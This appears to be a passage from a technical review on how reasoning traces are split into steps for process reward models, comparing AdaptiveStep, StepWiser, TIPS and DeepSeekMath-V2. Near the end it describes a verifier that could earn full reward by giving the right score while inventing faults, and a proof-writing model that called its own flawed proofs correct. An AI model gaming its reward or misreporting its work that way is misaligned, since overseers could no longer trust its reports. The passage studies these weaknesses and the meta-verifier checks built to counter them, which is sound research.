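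When each token a language model writes is an action, the situation is the entire text so far, so two traces that differ in one early word never reach the same situation afterward. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note that here their coverage measure essentially reduces to coverage of whole traces, which can require exponentially more data. If a new model is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to make each of 100 choices in a particular trace, it is about 13,800 times as likely to produce the whole trace.

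The theorem also concerns a fixed dataset, whereas R1's training generated new attempts as it went. For that kind of learning, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies a fundamental separation between outcome feedback and step feedback. The theorem therefore gives some support to DeepSeek's choice of outcome rewards, because it removes one general reason to think they must be inferior. But it does not show that they lose little compared with step rewards in DeepSeek's case.

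A polynomial factor can also make a large difference in practice. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) show that having only totals adds an unavoidable factor of H. They also show that when the outcome is not a sum, and a trace succeeds only if every step does, a learner may need on the order of 2 to the power H traces, even with good coverage.

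A combination lock with 20 two-way switches shows why. Random attempts cover both settings of each switch equally, but only about one attempt in a million opens the lock, and the failures all look alike. Step labels would reveal the right setting of each switch within a few attempts. One could rewrite the lock's reward as a sum by assigning all of it to the last switch, but each situation would then have to record every earlier setting, and C would itself be about a million, so the difficulty would only move from one assumption to the other. This is a worst case, since a trained model does much better than random guessing, but it resembles a hard problem on which every attempt fails.

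### What step labels would add

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that training a verifier to decide whether a reasoning chain reaches the right answer takes more examples when only the final answer is labeled than when each of the n steps is labeled. The difference is a factor on the order of n / ln n, which is 6.7 at 20 steps and 21.7 at 100. Guo's reasoning is that a learner that sees only outcomes has to search for the faulty step among n candidates, and final answers reveal its position slowly.

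This need not contradict Jia, Rakhlin and Xie. Their theorem is about learning to act, not learning to verify, and the polynomial factor it allows covers a factor of n / ln n.

The proof, however, does not establish the stated factor. Guo gives an upper bound on the verifier's error with step labels and a lower bound on its error with outcome labels. The ratio of the second to the first is ln T / ln(T/n), where T is the number of examples and n is the number of steps in each. For 10,000 examples of 20 steps, that is about 1.5. The sample sizes in the appendix also differ only by a logarithm, and there outcome labels need fewer examples than step labels. The better evidence is a measurement on MATH, a set of competition problems, where outcome labels needed 4.8 times as many examples. The formula for the stated factor predicts 5.4 at the average chain length in that measurement, or 4.1 after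 a correction for mistakes in the step labels. The close match is encouraging, but one measurement cannot establish how the advantage grows with length.

Even if the formula is right, it assumes the steps are already defined. It predicts an advantage of 6.7 for a chain divided into 20 steps, but 4.3 if the same chain is divided into 10 and 10.8 if it is divided into 40. The reasoning is the same in each case, so at most one of these three figures can be right. The formula also counts examples, not labels. One example with 20 step labels replaces 6.7 examples with one label each, so step supervision uses about three times as many labels in total. This is a good trade when problems or traces are scarce, but a poor one when an expert has to write every label.

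One condition in Guo's argument bears on what a step must be. The advantage exists only if models can reach the same answers through different intermediate steps, so that step labels carry information the answer lacks. A boundary that isolates a sentence fragment increases n but adds almost no such information. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a bound that points to the converse case, where outcome labels can teach a verifier about steps because the steps largely determine the outcome.

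Process supervision does not always require steps longer than a token. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies a learner that trains on complete chains of thought to produce each next token. For model classes of limited complexity (finite VC dimension), the number of examples the learner needs does not grow with the length of the chain. Every token acts as a label, so nobody has to divide the chain into steps. But the result applies to learning from demonstrations, and a developer scoring a model's own attempts has no demonstration to compare them with.

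Emadi asks more directly where the checks should go, comparing a reasoning chain to a production line inspected only at the end. Each stage makes good and bad earlier work harder to tell apart, so what the outcome reveals about an early step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps after it. In one example, a semiconductor process keeps at most 85% of the signal at each stage. Final tests on 10,000 wafers can then assess stages up to about 47 steps from the end, and doubling the number of wafers adds only about four more. Emadi says this case falls outside the conditions of the theorem by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, because coverage worsens exponentially with length.

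A check partway through restarts the decay. If every stage loses signal at the same rate, evenly spaced checks protect best against the worst case. If the rates differ, the checks should be closer together where the signal fades faster. To keep the amount of data manageable, the gaps between checks can grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the chain's length. None of this requires the checks to fall at natural divisions of the reasoning, which supports cutting a trace at regular intervals when no better rule is available.

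It does require a correct verdict at each check. Emadi acknowledges that this is not always possible, because a proof step that looks irregular may turn out to be valid given what follows. In such cases, moving the boundary by a few lines will not help. The obstacle is the difficulty of judging an intermediate step, which is DeepSeek's second complaint.

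## Experiments that move the step boundaries

The most direct way to test whether step boundaries matter is to move them and change nothing else, but few studies do this. Zheng and colleagues call the definition of a step a "frequently overlooked" tension in building PRMs. Papers that propose a new way to divide traces usually also change the data, the labels or the training method. Their results still give a rough idea of how much boundaries matter, provided one accounts for the other changes.

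### Cutting where the model is unsure

AdaptiveStep, the confidence-based method of Liu and colleagues, samples 30 solutions to each problem from a model and removes duplicates. It sets a probability threshold that 2% of the tokens fall below and ends a step immediately after each of those tokens, where the model was least confident. Each step then gets a hard label from eight rollouts, as in *Math-Shepherd*.

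Suppose a model is working out 3 × (1 + 1) and has low confidence in the digit it writes for 1 + 1. AdaptiveStep ends the step right after that digit, so the PRM can learn that solutions with a 2 there tend to succeed and solutions with a 3 there tend to fail. A PRM that scores only at line breaks gives one score to that digit and everything else on the line.

The case for these cuts rests partly on the claim that models rarely make decisions at line breaks. In solutions by a Mistral model, line breaks and formulas each made up 3.85% of all tokens, but line breaks were only 2.70% of the low-confidence tokens, while formulas were 21.03%. In the Llama model that Liu and colleagues examined, formulas were also overrepresented among low-confidence tokens, but so were line breaks, which made up 2.47% of all tokens and 6.69% of the low-confidence ones. Line breaks were overrepresented in code too,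 where the figures were 6.99% and 11.79%. So whether a line break marks a decision depends on the model and the subject.

Another of their findings about code looks mistaken. They write that 80% of the uncertain tokens fall in comments, although comments contain only 19% of tokens, and conclude that models are least sure when planning. But in their own table, comments make up about 20% of lines and about 74% of tokens. On those figures, models are only slightly less sure in comments than in the code itself.

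Liu and colleagues trained two mathematics PRMs on the same data, one built on Llama and one on Mistral. They compared these with two open PRMs that score at line breaks, *Math-Shepherd*'s and ER-PRM. In best-of-N selection, their Llama-based PRM did best in three of the four combinations of test set and solution-writing model. It did not do best in one of the two combinations that used MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They point out that the other two PRMs had trained on other problems from the same test collection, while theirs had used only training problems.

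That difference in data puts AdaptiveStep at a disadvantage, but the PRMs also differ in base model and in the number of rollouts behind each label, which may favor it. The result is less clear among PRMs with the same base model. On GSM8K, choosing among 64 solutions, AdaptiveStep's Llama-based PRM beat ER-PRM by 90.45% to 88.70%, but its Mistral-based PRM lost to *Math-Shepherd*'s by 85.82% to 86.50%.

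They also used the PRMs to guide a model as it wrote. Whenever the model's most likely next token had a probability below the threshold, the PRM scored the solution so far with each of the most likely tokens added. The model then continued with the highest-scoring token. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Test set and writing model | No PRM | *Math-Shepherd* (Mistral) | AdaptiveStep (Mistral) | ER-PRM (Llama) | AdaptiveStep (Llama) |
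|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Mistral | 77.10 | 75.66 | 77.33 | 75.13 | 79.53 |
| GSM8K, Llama | 81.80 | 81.73 | 82.56 | 81.58 | 83.47 |
| MATH500, Mistral | 25.00 | 27.60 | 26.80 | 27.80 | 28.60 |
| MATH500, Llama | 38.80 | 41.00 | 41.20 | 38.60 | 42.00 |

AdaptiveStep's PRMs helped in every case, while the line-break PRMs made results on GSM8K slightly worse. But switching AdaptiveStep's base model from Mistral to Llama added 0.8 to 2.2 points, as much as the choice of cuts seems to add in several of these comparisons. The test also suits AdaptiveStep, because the PRM has to judge single uncertain tokens, which are the positions AdaptiveStep's PRMs were trained on. That training is an advantage for guiding a model token by token, but the test does not show that AdaptiveStep's cuts are better for judging finished solutions.

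For programming, Liu and colleagues compared their PRM with an outcome reward model trained on the same data but with only the label at the end of each solution. The PRM chose better programs, especially from larger sets of candidates. This comparison is better controlled than those in mathematics, but it tests whether using steps helps, without varying where the steps begin and end.

AdaptiveStep estimates that its mathematics training data cost less than 70% as much to produce as either rival's. Some of the saving over ER-PRM came from running eight rollouts per step instead of 16, rather than from where the steps were divided. The effect of the divisions is easier to see in programming, where the average answer had 14.4 lines but only 5.69 AdaptiveStep steps, so it needed about 60% fewer sets of rollouts than labelling every line would.

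### Scoring at random positions

The most informative experiment in the AdaptiveStep paper kept the PRMs fixed and changed only where they scored each solution. Each PRM chose among 64 solutions to a problem by comparing their lowest scores. Liu and colleagues ran the test once with scores at the usual positions and once at five random positions.

| PRM | Usual positions | Accuracy there | Accuracy at random positions |
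|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep (Llama) | low-confidence tokens | 90.45 | 90.22 |
| AdaptiveStep (Mistral) | low-confidence tokens | 85.82 | 86.96 |
| *Math-Shepherd* (Mistral) | line breaks | 86.50 | 86.20 |
| ER-PRM (Llama) | line breaks | 88.70 | 87.71 |

Of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, three of the four PRMs got 3, 4 and 13 fewer right with random positions, and the fourth got 15 more right. Each accuracy has a sampling error of nearly a percentage point, so even the largest of these changes could be due to chance. Changing the model that produced the training data had a bigger effect. When the Mistral-based PRM was trained on the Llama model's solutions instead, its accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

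Liu and colleagues attribute the stability of their PRMs to the variety of positions in their training data. But *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM, trained on line breaks, was just as stable. A simpler explanation is that all these PRMs learned from rollouts, which can give a prefix a value wherever it ends. A solution that has gone badly wrong usually stays wrong, so a score at any later point can detect the mistake. If the mistake comes halfway through, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five random positions falls after it. If it comes in the last tenth, the chance is only 41%. On grade-school problems, though, wrong solutions need to score low only often enough for a correct one to be chosen.

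Exact boundaries, then, seem to matter very little for choosing among finished solutions to short problems. The result does not carry over to finding the first mistake, where the position of the score is part of the answer. It also provides little evidence about PRMs trained on human judgments of correctness, because there may be no sensible way to judge correctness in the middle of an expression.

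A study that uses no PRM gives similar evidence. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) measured a model's average uncertainty in each step and chose, from five traces, the one where this average changed most smoothly between steps. On problems from AIME 2025, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 40% to 53%. They split the traces into steps at double line breaks but report that their findings hold under other splitting rules. This is somewhat surprising, because their measure is a difference between neighbouring steps.

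### Letting the model mark its own steps

Xiong and colleagues changed the boundaries before training the PRM, replacing line breaks with their rules about purpose and phase. One of their examples is a problem that defines f(x) as x − 3 when x is at least 6 and as f(f(x + 5)) otherwise, and asks for f(5). Line breaks divide the solution into seven steps, one of which says only that f(5) = f(7). Following the rules, a language model divides the same text into three:

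1. expand f(5) to f(f(10));
2. work out that f(10) is 7 and substitute it;
3. work out that f(7) is 4 and give the answer.

Each of these contains a claim that a judge can check without guessing what comes next. A longer solution, about complex numbers, goes from 21 steps to 5.

Another of their examples shows a disadvantage of larger steps. The solution to a problem about remainders includes the law of cosines "for completeness", although the problem has no triangle. Splitting at line breaks happens to put this passage in its own step. The language model puts it in a step called "Final Calculation" with the sum that gives the answer, even though the rules require a new step at a side-note. A single verdict then has to cover both the irrelevant passage and the sum.

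Xiong and colleagues taught their reasoning models to mark steps this way using solutions drawn from 20,000 problems. They kept only solutions with correct answers, so confused passages like the one about cosines were probably rare in the training examples. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 6.0 steps per solution, compared with 9.6 under the line-break rule, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 6.8, compared with 9.9. Accuracy on MATH500 barely changed, at 44.7% compared with 44.2% for the smaller model and 73.3% in both cases for the larger one.

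They then trained judges on both kinds of step, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table gives average F1 on ProcessBench for hard rollout labels and for labels that require a step to keep enough of the previous prefix value.

| Training of the judge | Label for a good step | Line breaks | Self-marked steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | any rollout succeeds | 27.5 | 27.2 | −0.3 |
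| Supervised | enough value kept | 23.9 | 24.1 | +0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | any rollout succeeds | 32.4 | 36.1 | +3.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | enough value kept | 31.0 | 36.2 | +5.2 |

The paper leaves some doubt about which line-break judge scored 32.4. Another of its tables lists the same average, and almost identical results on the four parts of ProcessBench, under the label based on value kept. If the two line-break scores in the lower rows have been swapped, the gains become 5.1 and 3.8 points, so self-marked steps help by about the same amount either way.

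Scores on individual benchmarks changed more than the averages did. With supervised training on the any-rollout label, self-marked steps raised the score on grade-school problems by 5.6 points and lowered it on MATH problems by 5.0. With reinforcement learning on the value-kept label, the gain was 0.6 points on grade-school problems and 9.0 on problems from OlympiadBench. Harder problems have longer and less regular solutions, so it makes sense that better boundaries would help most there.

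Some of the effect of segmentation could be noise. The paper reports an average of 35.7 in one table and 38.7 in another for what appears to be the same supervised 7-billion-parameter judge, and that three-point discrepancy is not much smaller than the effect itself. Xiong and colleagues also ran the line-break comparison only at the smaller model size.

They say the results differ between the two training methods because reinforcement learning is more sensitive to noisy data. But the judges trained with reinforcement learning also wrote an analysis before giving a verdict, while the supervised judges gave only a verdict. A fragment such as "So, we have:" contains very little to analyze, so the written analysis could be what makes complete steps useful. Testing this would require a line-break judge trained with reinforcement learning but without written analysis, which the paper does not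 include.

The benchmark may also favour judges trained on self-marked steps. A language model divided ProcessBench's solutions into steps, so these are likely to look more like the steps a language model marked out for training than like raw line breaks. Part of the gain may come from this match in style, and the judges might rank differently on a benchmark that kept the original line breaks.

Merging existing steps changes the boundaries without changing the text. *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) joins neighbouring steps in a sliding window, gives each merged step a new label, and trains the PRM on large steps before small ones. The PRM learns from several step sizes, so the developer does not have to find the single right one. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) merges only two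 steps at a time. With four, a merged step might contain one positive, two negative and one neutral label, which are hard to combine into one. Prefix values avoid this difficulty because the merged step takes the value at its end.

### Cutting during reinforcement learning

In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare ways of dividing reasoning traces, including fixed-length cuts. They train a reasoning model together with a second model that judges its traces in slices. Their rule cuts each trace at delimiters, then joins neighbouring pieces until a new line of thought clearly begins or the slice reaches 320 tokens. The reasoning model's reward combines a score for the correct answer with the fraction of slices the judge considers sound.

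With this rule, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 54.0% to 61.3%. Having a language model choose the cuts gave 61.6%, and cutting at a fixed length gave 58.7%. Fixed-length cuts kept 4.7 of the 7.3 points gained, but some of that gain must come from the reward for correct answers, which does not depend on the slices. The exam has only 30 problems, so the 2.6-point gap between fixed-length cuts and the delimiter rule is less than one problem. If the gap is real, it suggests that some attention to content helps, but that a rule needing little compute gives nearly all of the benefit.

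Other methods cut where the model is uncertain, but their results do not show how much the cuts contribute. *PRPO* (2026) cuts at the largest spikes in entropy that are a minimum distance apart, and has a PRM score each segment. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pinpointing Crucial Steps*, take the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy and cut at those that signal a transition, such as "thus" or "however", while respecting sentence boundaries. Their method averaged 51.4% on four mathematics tests, against 44.8% for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. But it also introduced a new way of assigning credit, a two-stage curriculum and extra training data built from partial solutions to hard problems, any of which could account for the 6.6-point difference.

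Work on shortening reasoning compares cutting rules more directly, but it bears on PRMs only indirectly because it uses steps to decide what to penalise and involves no PRM. In *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) penalised a 14-billion-parameter model for using more segments than in its other attempts at the same problem. They compared cutting at keywords with cutting where the model's confidence dipped. Keyword cuts gave 64.72% accuracy and confidence cuts 64.91% with one reinforcement learning algorithm, and 64.63% and 64.81% with another.

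Each gap is two answers out of 1,080. The two rules also used different penalty strengths, and Song and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run. More importantly, training without a length penalty gave accuracies of 64.81% and 64.91%. Because the penalty hardly affects accuracy, these results show little about where to place step boundaries, and the near-tie is weak evidence that the two rules are equally good.

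The size of the steps had a clearer effect. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li et al., 2026) cuts reasoning traces at the first line break after about 350 tokens, ignoring content almost entirely. It then measures how much each step raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer. When a trace is too long, most of the penalty falls on steps that contribute little. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 47.7% to 53.4%, and its traces became 64% shorter.

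Steps of 150 tokens lowered its accuracy on MATH500 from 86.5% to 83.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that very short steps distort the estimates of each step's contribution, so the penalty falls on text the model needs. Steps of 650 tokens lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 33.9% to 29.0% and lengthened the traces by more than half. These effects are larger than those from the comparison of keywords and confidence, and they come from changing only the intended step size. The actual step sizes may have differed less than intended, however, because the method allows at most 25 steps and lengthens them if a trace would need more. If that limit stayed in place, the 150-token setting produced longer steps in any trace over 3,750 tokens, which would include many attempts at AIME problems.

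*Beyond Token Length* (2025) also finds that step size matters when training a model to reason more briefly. It compares steps defined as paragraphs, sentences, text split at words such as "wait", and paragraphs merged when their content is similar. Smaller steps generally shortened the output more but lowered accuracy. Merged paragraphs left responses of about 2,500 tokens, while treating every token as a step brought them below 1,000 but significantly lowered accuracy. If the training penalises each step, smaller steps also mean a stronger penalty. The accuracy loss may then reflect too much pressure to be brief, and a weaker penalty on small steps might avoid it.

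*SCOPE-RL* (2026) tested the other extreme, having no step boundaries. Its method uses a language model to label the steps of a trace and rewards the useful ones. One test kept the same judge and correctness requirement but collapsed the step labels into a single score for the trace. Average accuracy fell by 2.37 points, and the model used 25% more tokens. Step-level scores therefore helped in this method, but the loss from removing them was about as large as the loss from using fixed-length cuts in the experiment by Liu, Ye and colleagues.

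Developers can also make boundaries matter less by changing how reward is distributed within a step. Many methods give every token in a step the same reward, so a badly placed boundary rewards or penalises the wrong text. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) takes the reward a PRM gives to a step and redistributes it among the step's tokens. Adding ordinary step rewards to an outcome reward raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to 50.6%, and redistributing them raised it by another 3.2, to 53.8%. This shows that giving every token in a step the same reward can miss more than half of the available gain, even when the boundaries work reasonably well. The experiment did not move the boundaries, so it does not test whether redistribution makes up for bad ones.

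### How large the effects are

When segmentation has an effect in these experiments, it is usually between two and five points. Other choices in building a PRM can matter more. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* compared human and rollout labels and found a difference of 16.4 points on ProcessBench, though the two datasets also covered different problems. Xiong and colleagues found that judges trained with reinforcement learning on steps split at line breaks beat supervised judges trained on self-marked steps by at least 3.8 points. A developer with a weak PRM would probably do better to improve its labels or training before looking for better step boundaries.

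The main confound is that most new cutting rules change the number of steps as well as their positions. Self-marking reduced the number of steps by 38% for the smaller model and 31% for the larger one, and in programming AdaptiveStep used fewer than half as many steps as there were lines. Their benefits could come from placing boundaries well or from having fewer of them. The second explanation is plausible because Li and colleagues changed accuracy by three to five points just by changing the size of steps cut without regard to content.

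A better experiment would divide the same solutions in three ways: at self-marked steps, at the same number of random points, and at the same number of evenly spaced points. It would label all three versions using rollouts from the same model and train an identical PRM on each. The test should include solutions whose steps follow none of these rules, so that no PRM benefits from a familiar format. If the PRM trained on self-marked steps still performed best, its advantage would have to come from where the boundaries are. Otherwise, a developer could choose a step size that fits the labelling budget and stop looking for natural divisions in the reasoning.

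## Verifiers that reason before they judge, with and without steps

Most of the PRMs in these experiments are classifiers, which read a step and return a score without explanation. A generative verifier writes its reasoning before it gives a verdict. This makes it much better at finding errors, and it may also make step boundaries less necessary, because a model that reasons about a solution can choose which parts to examine. Some generative verifiers still need a label for every step, while others work without step boundaries.

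ThinkPRM and GenPRM, two early examples from 2025, learned by imitating written critiques. ThinkPRM's critiques were written by a larger model and filtered with human step labels. Its 14-billion-parameter version has an average F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench. GenPRM filtered its critiques with rollouts, and its 32-billion-parameter version reaches 77.6. Both scores come from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*.

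### A separate analysis for every step

Xiong and colleagues instead trained their StepWiser judge on its own attempts. The judge receives the problem, the solution so far and one new step. It writes an analysis of the step's goal, logic and calculations, then gives a verdict of "Positive" or "Negative". The reward during reinforcement learning depends only on the verdict, not the analysis, and is 1 if the verdict matches the step's label and 0 if it doesn't.

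The labels come from 16 rollouts at the end of each step. The rule that worked best adds the success rate after the step to 0.8 times the change in the chance that at least one of four continuations succeeds, and labels the step good if the sum is positive. Suppose the success rate was 0.9 before a step and only one of the 16 rollouts after it succeeds. The step would be good under *Math-Shepherd*'s hard label, which requires only one successful rollout, but it is bad under this rule because the chance of success fell so sharply.

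Good steps outnumber bad ones, so a judge can get a high reward by approving nearly everything. Xiong and colleagues therefore discarded good steps until the two labels were equally common. Without this balancing, the 7-billion-parameter judge's average F1 on ProcessBench fell from 60.5 to 47.9.

The table separates the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of the written analysis. Its figures are average F1 scores on ProcessBench. All the judges were trained on labels that require a step to keep enough of the value of the prefix before it.

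| Judge | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, supervised training | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Written analysis, imitating selected examples | 23.1 | not reported |
| Verdict only, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Written analysis, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

For the smaller model, nearly all of the gain comes from reinforcement learning. For the larger model, the written analysis adds another 12.6 points, presumably because a stronger model has more reasoning ability to use. Writing an analysis is not enough by itself, since the small judge that imitated a fixed set of analyses did slightly worse than the classifier.

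With the best labels, the larger judge reached 61.9, compared with 39.7 for a classifier trained on the same labels. Xiong and colleagues tested segmentation only on the smaller model, so this 22.2-point gain can't be fairly compared with the 3.7 to 5.2 points that self-marked steps added over line breaks. On the smaller model, replacing the classifier with a judge that reasons and learns by reinforcement added 4.9 to 7.1 points on line-break steps and 8.9 to 12.1 points on self-marked ones. The judge's training therefore matters about twice as much as the position of the steps.

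Much of the advantage disappears when the judge has to improve a model's answers. Xiong and colleagues had the judge check each step as a 7-billion-parameter model wrote it, and the model rewrote rejected steps up to five times. Average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems rose from 57.4% to 63.2%, compared with 61.5% when the classifier trained on the same labels checked the steps. Labelling the steps for the larger model took about 14 days on eight A100 processors, and training the judge took another five.

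StepWiser therefore still faces the full difficulty of defining steps. Step boundaries determine what the judge reads, what its labels measure and how many times it runs.

### Step labels that earn no reward

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* introduced TIPS in September 2026, a method that keeps the steps but trains the verifier without step labels. The verifier reads a complete solution divided into numbered paragraphs, reasons about them in writing, marks each one 1 or 0, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. The reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so the paragraph marks don't directly affect the reward.

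The marks can still improve because the training method, GRPO, reinforces whole responses. When several attempts to judge the same solution reach different verdicts, training makes every token of the successful attempts more likely, including the reasoning and the marks. In one example, a solution had to evaluate 0 raised to an enormous positive power. It used the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1, and gave the answer 1. A 4-billion-parameter model detected that this rule has the base and the exponent the wrong way round, marked the paragraph wrong and rejected the answer. Looking for the error led to the right verdict, so training would make the model more likely to look for errors.

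An inequality describes when this should work. Let Z be the verifier's written reasoning, Y the true labels of the steps, D whether the final answer is correct, and R the model's internal representation of the solution before it starts writing. H measures uncertainty in bits, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

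The left side is the information that the written reasoning adds about which steps are correct. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome before the verifier reasons. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to P_e, the verifier's error rate on outcomes. The last is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the correct label of every step.

Suppose half of the solutions are correct and the verifier cannot tell which before it writes, so the first term is 1 bit. If 10% of its verdicts are wrong, the next term is 0.47. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the last term is 0 and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. But if the step labels predict the outcome only 80% of the time, the last term is 0.72 and the right side is negative, so the reasoning need not contain any information about the steps to satisfy the inequality.

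Even under ideal conditions, the guarantee is weak. The outcome is binary, so the right side of the inequality can never exceed 1 bit, while finding the first error among 20 steps can take more than 4 bits. Reasoning that established only that there was an error somewhere would satisfy the inequality. The case for TIPS therefore depends on its experiments.

Training on 3,200 solutions to problems from the MATH collection, labelled only by outcome, raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's average F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, two much stronger models with no special training for the task, scored just over 79, though OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9. A related 4-billion-parameter model that doesn't reason at length before answering rose from 63.8 to 77.7. This second model reached only 61.7 when trained as a classifier on rollout labels. Its improvement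 depended on written reasoning. When it had to mark the paragraphs without reasoning in writing first, training added 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

TIPS did not get these results by making the models better at mathematics in general. It raised the reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2026 by less than a point. When the developers instead trained the other model to solve problems, its AIME accuracy rose by 2.5 points, but its ProcessBench score fell by one point.

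As with StepWiser, getting better at finding errors did little to help the model choose answers. When the reasoning model picked one of eight solutions, it was right 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after. Perfect selection would have scored 78.1%. A model can evidently recognise the best of several solutions even if it is poor at locating the first mistake in a bad one, so ProcessBench scores are an unreliable guide to a verifier's usefulness for best-of-N selection.

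Two annotators with doctoral-level training also checked the weaker TIPS verifier's judgments on 60 solutions. It located the first error correctly in 47 and explained the error correctly in 38 of those. In the other nine, its explanation was wrong even though the location was right, which a benchmark of error positions cannot detect.

The gains were smaller for agents, models that act through tools over many turns. The reasoning model's accuracy at finding the first bad action rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, even if every action it took was reasonable. Its step labels are then weak predictors of the outcome, which makes the last term of the inequality large.

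Step boundaries affect TIPS much less than they affect StepWiser. Moving a paragraph break changes which marks the verifier must produce, but it cannot make the reward wrong, since the reward depends only on the final answer. A developer still needs reasonable paragraph breaks to use the marks, but can choose those breaks after training.

### Why the two studies disagree about outcome labels

Xiong and colleagues had come to the opposite conclusion about training on outcomes. Their judge scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, while RL-TANGO, a verifier that also examines each step but is rewarded only for its verdict on the final answer, scored 43.9. They took this as strong evidence that labels for individual steps give a much richer signal.

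The most likely explanation for the disagreement is the model each study started from. StepWiser's larger judge and RL-TANGO both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and TIPS had trouble with that model too. In TIPS, the model's outcome predictions improved rapidly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. It had apparently learned to tell that a solution was wrong without locating the error. A version first trained on R1's outputs, which already tended to check its work as a result, improved on both measures and kept those gains. Outcome labels may teach models to find errors only if the models already look for them.

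The studies also differ in that RL-TANGO trained its verifier together with the model whose solutions it judged, while TIPS used a fixed set of solutions. More importantly, neither study compares step labels with outcome labels on a strong reasoning model while keeping everything else the same. The rollout-trained model compared with TIPS is a classifier, so its low score could come from the labels or from the lack of reasoning.

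*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trains the same reasoning model as TIPS on step labels, but for agents' actions instead of mathematics. It also notes that if the verifier is rewarded only when every step label is right, one wrong label reduces the reward to zero, so the model rarely has anything to learn from. StepWiser avoids this problem by judging one step at a time, and TIPS avoids it by ignoring the step labels.

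The evidence so far suggests that a developer with a weak base model probably still needs step labels, and therefore has to divide solutions into steps. If the model already reasons well, outcome labels may be enough, at least in subjects where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

### DeepSeek's verifier without fixed steps

DeepSeek objected in its R1 report that steps are hard to define, and later built a verifier that needs no step labels or fixed step boundaries. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a model to write mathematical proofs. Outcome rewards don't suit this task because many proof problems have no final answer to check.

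The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults in ordinary prose, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its overall logic is sound but it has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a serious gap. To train the verifier, DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematician's, so it still got half the reward for giving 0.5 to a proof the mathematician had scored 0.

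Under this reward, the verifier could earn full marks on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same weakness in other generative reward models, whose developers expect that rewarding correct verdicts will also produce good critiques.

DeepSeek closed the loophole with another model, the meta-verifier, which judges the verifier's analysis. It checks whether the proof contains what the analysis describes, whether the alleged faults are real, and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek trained it on analyses that experts had rated, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores. But that rating was part of the verifier's training reward, so new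 ratings from experts would have been better evidence that the analyses had improved.

The meta-verifier checks whether the faults a verifier reports are real, but not whether the verifier missed any. It is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even when the proof contains obvious errors. A verifier that misses an error can still be penalized if its score is wrong, but a proof with two fatal errors deserves a 0 whichever one the verifier finds. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also checks whether a verifier found the errors that experts had marked. This stricter check ignores errors after the first fatal one, much as PRM800K's annotators usually stopped at the first negative step.

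With both models trained, DeepSeek could label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of each proof.
2. The meta-verifier examines every analysis that reports a fault several times, and a majority vote decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault proves genuine, the proof gets a 1.
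5. Proofs that fit neither case go to an expert or out of the dataset.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks. The procedure relies on the fact that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one.

This addresses DeepSeek's earlier complaint about the quality and cost of labels, though each proof now needs many analyses. DeepSeek had also criticized PRMs for the burden of retraining a reward model, but it retrained its own verifier in successive rounds as the proof-writing model improved.

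The proof-writing model also learned to judge its own work. Shao and colleagues had noticed that it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them, so they had it follow each proof with an analysis in the verifier's format. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the self-analysis made up 24%. For a worthless proof, the model receives a reward of 0.24 if it describes the faults accurately and nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

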